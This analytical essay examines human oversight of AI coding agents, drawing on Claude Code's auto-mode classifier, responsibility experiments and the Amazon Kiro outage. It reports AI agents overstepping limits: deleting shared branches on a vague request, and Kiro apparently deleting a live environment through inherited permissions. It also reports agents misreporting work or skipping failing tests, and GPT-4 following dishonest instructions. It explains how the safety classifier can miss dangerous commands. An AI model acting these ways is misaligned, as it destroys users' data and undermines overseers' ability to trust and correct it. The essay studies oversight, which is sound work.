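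### What happens to a proposed action

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, and usually store copies of them on a shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected a group by name pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

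Under manual approval, the agent can read files freely, but before running a command like this one it shows a prompt and waits for the user to answer. Users can reduce these prompts by writing standing rules that allow certain commands, or they can bypass permission checks altogether, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments.

In auto mode, the same command goes through these steps:

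1. Claude Code compares it with any rules that the user or employer has set. A "deny" rule stops it, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. If no rule applies, most reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead, since the programmer can review and undo those edits later.
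3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. In the March version, a quick first pass leaned towards blocking, and anything it flagged got a slower second look.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

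The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It judges whether the user authorised the action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to force-push a particular branch authorises a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, but a request to clean up a repository does not. Auto mode would block the deletion in the branch incident because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

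Returning to manual approval requires someone to be there, and in a scripted run there is usually nobody to ask. The March version ended such a run when the number of blocks reached the limit, but now the agent keeps working without the blocked action. A user can also set a restriction in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying, and the classifier will then block a deployment. But the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops that message.

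This moves the user most of the way from approver to observer on Feng and colleagues' scale. The level may not change on ExxonMobil's scale, because other means of limiting the damage can replace approval at A3.

### How people supervised agents before the change

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how people used agents while the approval prompt was still the default. The study used two sources of data. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's public programming interface. The researchers could examine each of these calls only in isolation. The second was Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, though nearly all of that work was programming. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records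 and the researchers did not read them.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cited the same figures but reported that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

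The interruptions are weak evidence that users are vigilant. Users who approve each step can refuse it before it starts, so those who stop approving have more reason to interrupt even if they pay no more attention than before. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, it found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not listed separately among the common reasons.

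In the other dataset, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop. This is probably an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, although some customers may also review results in ways that Anthropic cannot see. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

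Anthropic's study also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. The two findings are broadly consistent, though the survey relies on practitioners' reports rather than on their software's tool calls. Both predate auto mode, so neither shows how much people supervise agents when an automated check is the default.

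Anthropic concluded from its own data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were making use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

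METR's five-hour estimate is for a 50% success rate in tests where failure has no real consequences, so a programmer who declines to leave such a model alone with a five-hour job may be making a sensible choice. Anthropic acknowledges that the five hours and the 45 minutes are not directly comparable, since the first is how long a person would need and the second is how long the agent ran. The overhang is a gap between capability and autonomy, and ExxonMobil's procedure creates such a gap on purpose. Whether the gap is worth closing depends on what people catch when they do check.

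### Testing the approve button

In August, Anthropic published an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands. The refund shop could test its reviewer the same way.

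The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
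| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both auto mode and a human reviewer, and stopped every command that either one flagged, it would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Presumably some of the commands that auto mode wrongly allows also look harmless to a person.

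Testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have expected every prompt to be harmless, or found the commands hard to read.

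A company that hopes to use people more sparingly could have auto mode handle the routine approvals and show a person only a few prompts, which would leave that person less tired. But if a fresh reviewer caught 17% of the commands that auto mode missed, the combined catch rate would be only about 91%. The assumption that the refund desk's reviewer could properly examine one request in five now looks, if anything, generous.

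In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether they are exercising judgement, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic compares it with the rate for plans covering a whole piece of work, which users reject 39% of the time. The comparison suggests that people do exercise judgement about the direction of the work, but it exaggerates the difference. Refusing a command is closer to a veto, whereas users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so many of those rejections are probably requests for revision.

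Many users had also stopped answering prompts before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let shell commands run without approval. Some rules allowed every command, and many more allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Without auto mode, these users' commands would often have run unchecked.

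Anthropic's third comparison used real sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic had a model grade the worst harm in each session, counting harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

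### How much the evidence supports

The experiment is good evidence that a person clicking through prompts offers little protection, but weaker evidence about a programmer working on a system they care about. The testers had no stake in the code and lost nothing by approving a bad command. An engineer who would have to restore a deleted database has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

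The comparison of flagged sessions has a different problem, because nobody assigned sessions to modes at random. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an earlier version of its documentation, recommends manual mode for sensitive work. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm and could look worse even if the person catches more of it than the automated checks do. The safety systems may also flag sessions in the two modes for different reasons. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example, the harmful share of its flagged sessions would fall without any improvement in safety. The difference between 6.3% and 2.4% is therefore compatible with a real benefit, but cannot show how large it is.

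A check must also let harmless commands through, but one that blocked every command would have scored 100% in the experiment. The August announcement does not give the rate at which auto mode or the testers wrongly blocked harmless commands. Anthropic's March engineering post reported that, on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The post also reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

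Because dangerous actions are rare, even a wrong-block rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure), then at the March error rates the check would stop about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. Each mistake does fairly little harm, since the agent usually finds another route. But a user who has seen many mistaken blocks may approve the next blocked action without reading it, which would bring back the fatigue that auto mode was meant to remove.

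Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, a piece on Anthropic's own site, that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a block. Vorwerck takes this as a sign that the classifier is working. It could equally mean that the classifier interrupts legitimate work, because the number of correct blocks is not known. One Gusto engineer said that the blocks he saw made sense.

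Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because auto mode makes its models more useful for long tasks. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and the August announcement reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. This interest doesn't make the experiment wrong, and an outside vendor recorded the testers' choices. But Anthropic chose which comparisons to make, and the main one is with typical users, who approve most requests.

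In its March post, the company conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and warned against using it as a direct replacement for careful review of important infrastructure. The figures published in August do not overturn that assessment, because they do not report careful reviewers separately. After an outage, Amazon went back to requiring human sign-off.

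In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside programmer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, mainly those about resistance to planted instructions, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Like a lower limit on the refund agent's payment account, restricting access reduces the damage an agent can do, whether a person or an automated check approves its actions.

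### Who answers when the check is wrong

Users and their employers keep the formal authority to decide. A user can switch back to manual approval with a keystroke, and an administrator can disable auto mode for everyone. But in practice, the classifier now decides whether many individual actions go ahead. Anthropic writes the classifier's default rules. Customers can change those rules, but not the thresholds Anthropic sets for returning to manual approval.

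These defaults can change considerably. In March, the classifier's rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the version that other programmers usually build on. The current documentation lists such pushes as allowed in auto mode if the content passes the other rules. A team can still protect its main branch on the server, but one that relied on the old rule and missed the change would have lost a safeguard without deciding to give it up.

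Employers who want a person to approve certain actions have to choose their settings carefully. A "deny" rule set by an administrator always applies. An "ask" rule for the usual command that pushes code triggers a prompt, but misses the same command written slightly differently. If the employer adds a softer block to the classifier's instructions, an individual developer can override it with a personal exception. Anthropic discloses this limit, but an administrator who has not read the configuration guide could easily believe that human approval is required when it is not.

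The person with the power to stop an action may also be elsewhere. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. Human review has moved from individual commands to the finished work, and the 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence that it may be more effective there. However, a pull request shows only changes to code, and reviewing it in the morning would not restore somebody else's data that the agent had deleted overnight.

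Some customers limit what they let auto mode approve. Zhou goes back to approving each step when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto checks every action by hand when a session can affect live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most.

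Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. This advice is sensible, but it relies on users to recognise high-stakes actions in advance, and the default setting removes the prompt that might have alerted them. The classifier's rules reduce this risk by blocking production deployments and many irreversible deletions unless the user has clearly asked for them. The remaining danger comes mostly from cases where the classifier is wrong about what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

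When that happens, the user has never seen the command and could have prevented it only by choosing a different mode beforehand. In Baum and colleagues' view, that choice is enough to make the user answerable, although the argument is weaker if the user only kept the default. The employer has more control than the user, because it can set rules for everyone and decide which systems the agent can reach. Anthropic had the most control over the error, since it built both the agent and the check. It publishes its error rates, but as Bovens points out, giving people information is not enough for accountability. A dissatisfied subscriber can cancel, but that does not oblige anyone at Anthropic to explain why the classifier allowed a particular command.

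Manual approval could turn a tired programmer into a moral crumple zone, held responsible for approving a command even though the experiment suggests they had little chance of noticing its danger. Auto mode removes the approval, which was misleading evidence that the programmer had consented to the risk. Since mid-October, according to Anthropic's release notes, the activity records that Claude Code can export have shown whether a decision came from the classifier or a standing rule. An employer that collects these records can establish that no person approved the command, but it still has to decide whether to question the programmer who started the session, the administrator who left auto mode on, or Anthropic.

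## Experiments on how delegation changes human responsibility

When Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, it recorded what they approved, but not whether they would have felt responsible for the damage. Other researchers have asked overseers how responsible they feel and tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them.

Felt responsibility is a person's sense of being responsible for an outcome. Attributed responsibility is the share that other people assign to her. She is actually accountable only if, as Bovens requires, someone can make her explain what she did and impose consequences. A reviewer at the refund desk may feel responsible for a refusal that nobody asks her about, or lose her job over one she never noticed. Experimenters can measure feelings and attributions with a questionnaire, but they can rarely create real accountability, because a participant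 who crashes a simulated drone faces no real consequences.

### Overseeing a drone with fewer options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people from Prolific, an online research panel, to oversee a simulated delivery drone, and analysed answers from 274 of them. Each participant watched ten flight videos. Thirty seconds into each one, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

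Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine situations the correct action was always among those left, so anyone with a single option who clicked on it saved the drone. This group's greater accuracy therefore follows from the design. More surprisingly, participants with two options did not do significantly better than those with six. The system removed the least suitable actions first, and participants may have been able to dismiss those without help.

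In the tenth situation every action led to a crash, so all participants had a crash to judge. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference between two, four and six options. They had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed a small decline. Still, it seems designers can remove many options before an overseer stops feeling responsible.

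Faas and colleagues explain the result with two conditions that philosophers commonly place on moral responsibility. The causal condition is that a person's actions contributed to the outcome, and the epistemic condition is that she understood the situation well enough, including why the drone was about to crash and how she could have prevented it. Together these come close to the control that Matthias requires. The questionnaire covered both with statements such as "I could have prevented the drone from crashing" and "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone". Participants with one option gave lower ratings on both. The lower rating for knowledge is odd, because every group watched the same videos and saw the same instruments. Perhaps people with nothing to decide had less reason to study them.

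A pseudo-choice is an option that a person can select but cannot improve the outcome by selecting. Participants could reject every action, but this was a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone. They did so in fewer than 2% of about 2,800 decisions. A reviewer at the refund desk would have a pseudo-choice if they could click "reject" but the payment went out anyway. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices to keep overseers feeling responsible. In their view, such oversight should not satisfy the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

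Their own data give more cause for this worry than they acknowledge. They conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in the crash that participants were judging. A participant with six options could no more save the drone than one with a single option, yet she felt more responsible. She had some reason to, because her choices had mattered in the nine earlier situations and she could not know that the tenth was different. Still, how responsible participants felt seems to have depended on the options on the screen, not on their power to change the result. A deployer that gave its reviewers two useless options might therefore put them in a moral crumple zone without their knowing it, where they sincerely accept the blame for outcomes they could not prevent.

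Participants in the one-option group did not clearly assign the responsibility they declined to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility, for example, did not differ significantly between the groups. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire did not cover the deployer, although in a real drone service the deployer would usually decide how much choice its overseers get.

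### Delegating a lie

The drone overseers had nothing to gain from a crash, but in other cases the person who delegates would profit from misconduct. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied such a case with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

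Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. The share who were honest depended heavily on the method:

| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for every number, such as reporting a 2 as a 2 | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
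| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to plausible deniability. Someone who writes rules has to state that the machine should report a 2 as a 6, while someone who turns a dial towards profit gets much the same result without stating the lie.

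The honesty rate for the dial needs careful interpretation because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. People who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed rate. But random choices would also have put only about 14% of people at the most dishonest setting. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the cheaters cheated to the fullest extent. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

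A manager at the online shop who wanted to refuse valid claims could write a rule to refuse them, and an auditor who found the rule would know whom to ask. She could instead tell the agent to keep refund costs down. If the agent then refused valid claims, she could say she never asked for that, and might even believe it. Her instruction would still be on file, though, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

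Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language to both machines and people. They asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the die-roll instructions, but there was no good evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants wanted an average of 83% of their income declared when they instructed machines and 85% when they instructed people.

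The agents themselves differed much more. In the die-roll game, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests and human agents 42%, although the humans could lose part of a bonus by refusing. In the tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% and 26%. An employee who receives a dishonest instruction can refuse it, as most human agents did in these games. A company that replaces that employee with software may lose this check without noticing, because refusing was never part of the job description.

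These tests used GPT-4 and other language models from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are poor evidence about current systems. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's message also reduced compliance sharply. The results for the dial and the rules should remain valid for longer, because those machines were simple programs and the dishonesty came from the people.

Köbis and colleagues measured how participants behaved. They also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. It is plausible that people cheated more with the dial because they felt less responsible, but this is an inference from their behavior.

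### Failures that users report

People who delegate real work have usually not asked for misconduct and may not notice it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected accounts of such cases from eight Reddit communities, many devoted to coding tools. They searched 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for delegation failures, which they define as cases where an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations. They excluded cases where the agent merely failed to solve a problem.

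The researchers drafted categories from 120 posts, used a language model to search for any they had missed, and settled on 23 categories in seven groups. The model then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures across 4,367 posts. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 95 posts. About 95% of the failures it reported were genuine, but it had found only about two-thirds of those present.

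| Group | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 1,921 | 29.0% | Running on without progress |
| Adherence to instructions and plans | 1,778 | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 1,148 | 17.3% | Reporting work the agent did not do |
| Limits of autonomy | 1,037 | 15.7% | Taking a drastic step without asking |
| Social norms | 449 | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows |
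| Exposure of information | 163 | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 127 | 1.9% | Skipping a failing test instead of fixing the code |

Among failures over the limits of autonomy, 276 involved an agent that took a consequential action without permission, while only 81 involved an agent that asked when it didn't need to. These counts don't show how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or alarms them, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. The failures these users had encountered most often were not the ones reported most often on Reddit.

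In the same survey, each participant rated five of 23 kinds of failure. Participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 kinds. Bypassing a security control was one of the two kinds they rated most serious. If they are right, overseers are least likely to meet the epistemic condition when failures are most serious. Misrepresentation by the agent makes the condition even harder to meet. In 679 of the Reddit cases, the agent gave a false account of its actions, and a user who relied on that account would repeat the error to anyone who later asked what had happened.

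These ratings record what people expect to notice, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what they actually notice. It gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python a coding agent and six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not reveal. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill helped (the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners 17%), but experience with AI agents did not. People can therefore feel well informed about an agent's work when they are not, so the drone questionnaire is limited as evidence of what its respondents actually knew.

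Neither team asked users whom they held responsible. When the experienced users in the survey by Mittal and colleagues described how they would avoid a repeat of the failure, they most often said they would change their own instructions. They may have thought that preventing the failure was partly their responsibility, or instructions may just be the easiest thing to change.

### Whom other people blame

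Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, measured how people assign responsibility in four online experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with a partner, who was a colleague in some versions and an AI system in others. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The text did not indicate whether the employee or the partner had caused the mistake.

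Participants divided responsibility on a 100-point scale and gave the employee 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI system. This held even when they imagined being the employee, so they accepted more blame themselves when they could have put it on the AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a belief that the AI system had less freedom to act than the person.

The drone overseers seem to have reacted in the opposite way, since they accepted less responsibility when the AI system did more. This is probably because they watched the system remove their options, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues' readers knew nothing about the bank's procedures and apparently assumed that the employee could have overruled her partner. Customers and journalists usually don't know an organization's procedures either. If they make the same assumption about an overloaded reviewer,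 they will blame her for more than she controlled.

The scale also allowed only two answers, so participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank that had paired its employee with the software or to the company that built the software.

### Experiments with professionals

Because participants in the simulated task were randomly given one option or six, the number of options is the likely reason the groups felt differently. But the size of the effect may not carry over to an air traffic controller or a loan officer, who has training and colleagues, and whose career is at stake. A professional might feel more responsible than an online participant because she could lose her licence, or less responsible because she has approved ten thousand similar cases without trouble. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the related criticism that the whole field relies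 mostly on theory or on artificial checking tasks with indirect measures.

A few experiments have used professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In 2023 they chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. Some received advice from an AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This group followed its advice as often as others followed a system that ignored both characteristics.

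These professionals knew about the problem and were free to reject the advice, so they largely met both conditions that Faas and colleagues describe, but this did not stop the discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, participants said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. These responses suggest that the employer also bears some responsibility, because it sets the priorities and could provide the guidance. The experiment measured what the overseers did but not how responsible they felt.

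Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling professionals that they are responsible improves their decisions. They asked 96 licensed physicians to diagnose ten written cases. The physicians made a first diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change their diagnosis if the advice disagreed with it. Each group of 24 read a different statement about how doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility.

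Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 60% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59% in a control group that read no such statement. Those who read that responsibility was shared equally got 50%, though this drop could be due to chance. The most accurate group, at 72%, saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. An employer that only writes "the reviewer is responsible" into its policy may therefore establish who is to blame without improving decisions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small and the cases were adapted from examination questions. Liu and Wu also did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so the reminders may have worked simply by making them look again.

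In German malpractice cases, court-appointed experts often have a decisive influence on whether the court finds that a doctor acted reasonably. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 248 German physicians to imagine themselves in that role. The physicians read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the chemotherapy dose. This measures attributed responsibility, but it comes closer to accountability than the other measures because it uses the question a court would ask.

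In two versions of the story, the doctor gave the same non-standard dose. Physicians rated the decision's reasonableness at about 6.1 out of 7 when the AI system had recommended that dose, and at 5.3 when the doctor had overridden the system's recommendation of the standard dose. American laypeople, who might serve on a jury, made a similar distinction, but German laypeople did not. Doctors who rejected a non-standard recommendation received no clear penalty, so the risk lies mainly in overriding a standard one.

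A rating above 5 is still fairly favourable, and a court would hear much more evidence. But a doctor who disagrees with the software has a reason to follow it that is unrelated to the patient. If she follows conventional advice and the patient is harmed, she can expect her peers to find her decision reasonable. She loses some of that protection when she uses her right to refuse the advice.

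## The Amazon outage and the permissions an AI agent inherited

Employers often decide who was at fault after a failure, but most of these experiments left them out. Amazon made that judgment after an outage in December 2025, and it had also developed the AI agent that its engineers were using. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, what they are spending. It seems to have done little harm, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about whether the tool or its user was to blame.

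### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times published its account on 19 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that an application runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages in recent months and that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". A second outage reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool.

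Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Computing, storage and databases kept working. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company had also told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

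Amazon accepts that an AI tool was in use. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon also called the event brief without saying how long it lasted. The claims about the deletion and the 13 hours therefore come only from anonymous sources, and the claim about the misconfigured role comes only from Amazon. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can only delete an environment if somebody has given it the access to do so.

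### How the agent got an engineer's permissions

In AWS's access system, a role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read a database or delete a server. An agent can acquire an engineer's permissions in four steps:

1. The engineer takes on a role and receives temporary credentials, which work like a building pass that expires.
2. She starts the agent in her own session, and it sends its commands with her credentials.
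3. The access system checks whether the role allows each command. Unless the agent has an identity of its own, the system treats the command as hers.
4. If the role allows the command, it runs.

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". If both accounts are correct, Kiro had those extra permissions too.

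Two checks might still have prevented the deletion. One was Kiro's authorisation prompt, which appears by default before Kiro acts, although users can configure which actions it may take. Amazon did not say in its statements whether the engineer had turned this prompt off or had approved the deletion. If the prompt was off, this was a case of autonomous deployment, but if the engineer approved the deletion, it was supervised deployment in which the supervisor made a mistake. The senior employee's remark about engineers not intervening suggests that the prompt was off.

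The other check was approval by two people, which Gizmodo explains Kiro's changes would normally have needed. But this engineer had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees, and Kiro, as an extension of the engineer, could push the change without approval. On this account nobody broke the two-person rule, because it did not apply to someone with that much access. A company might reasonably exempt an experienced engineer because it trusts her judgement, but here the exemption also covered an agent that did not have that judgement.

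The principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, is to give each person or program only the permissions its task requires. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a developer's blog post reprinted by the AI Incident Database, recommends applying this to agents by giving them their own permissions, read-only by default, with a list of allowed actions and extra approval for destructive ones. With such permissions, Kiro's deletion command would have failed however much access the engineer had. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle to chains of agents.

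Narrow roles have drawbacks. Someone must predict what the agent will need, and if the agent is often refused access, people will be tempted to widen its role. At the refund desk, a payment account with a £50 limit would delay every legitimate refund of £60. The inconvenience seems small for deleting a live environment, because engineers should rarely need to do it and could usually wait for somebody to check.

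### Whether a person would have done the same

Amazon is right that a manual action could have caused the same problem, since anyone with that role could have deleted the environment. But that doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do it. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test environment, which no customers depend on, and a tired engineer could mistake a live environment for a test one. An engineer who knew that customers were using the system would probably have looked for a repair that kept it running. Neither side's account includes the instructions Kiro received, so it is hard to tell whether Kiro lacked this information or had it and chose badly.

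Unneeded permissions may also be more dangerous when an agent has them. An engineer can go years with permission to delete an environment and never consider using it. An agent trying to complete a task may use any method its role allows, so a previously harmless mistake in the access controls can cause damage.

The number of changes also matters. Suppose a team makes 10,000 changes a year to live systems by hand and 50,000 with agents, and one change in 10,000 causes an outage either way (these figures are invented). The team would go from one outage a year to five, although the agents were no more error-prone than the engineers. Amazon's statement about the frequency of mistakes could therefore be true even if AI tools were leading to more outages. It would help to know whether the company was counting mistakes per change or per year.

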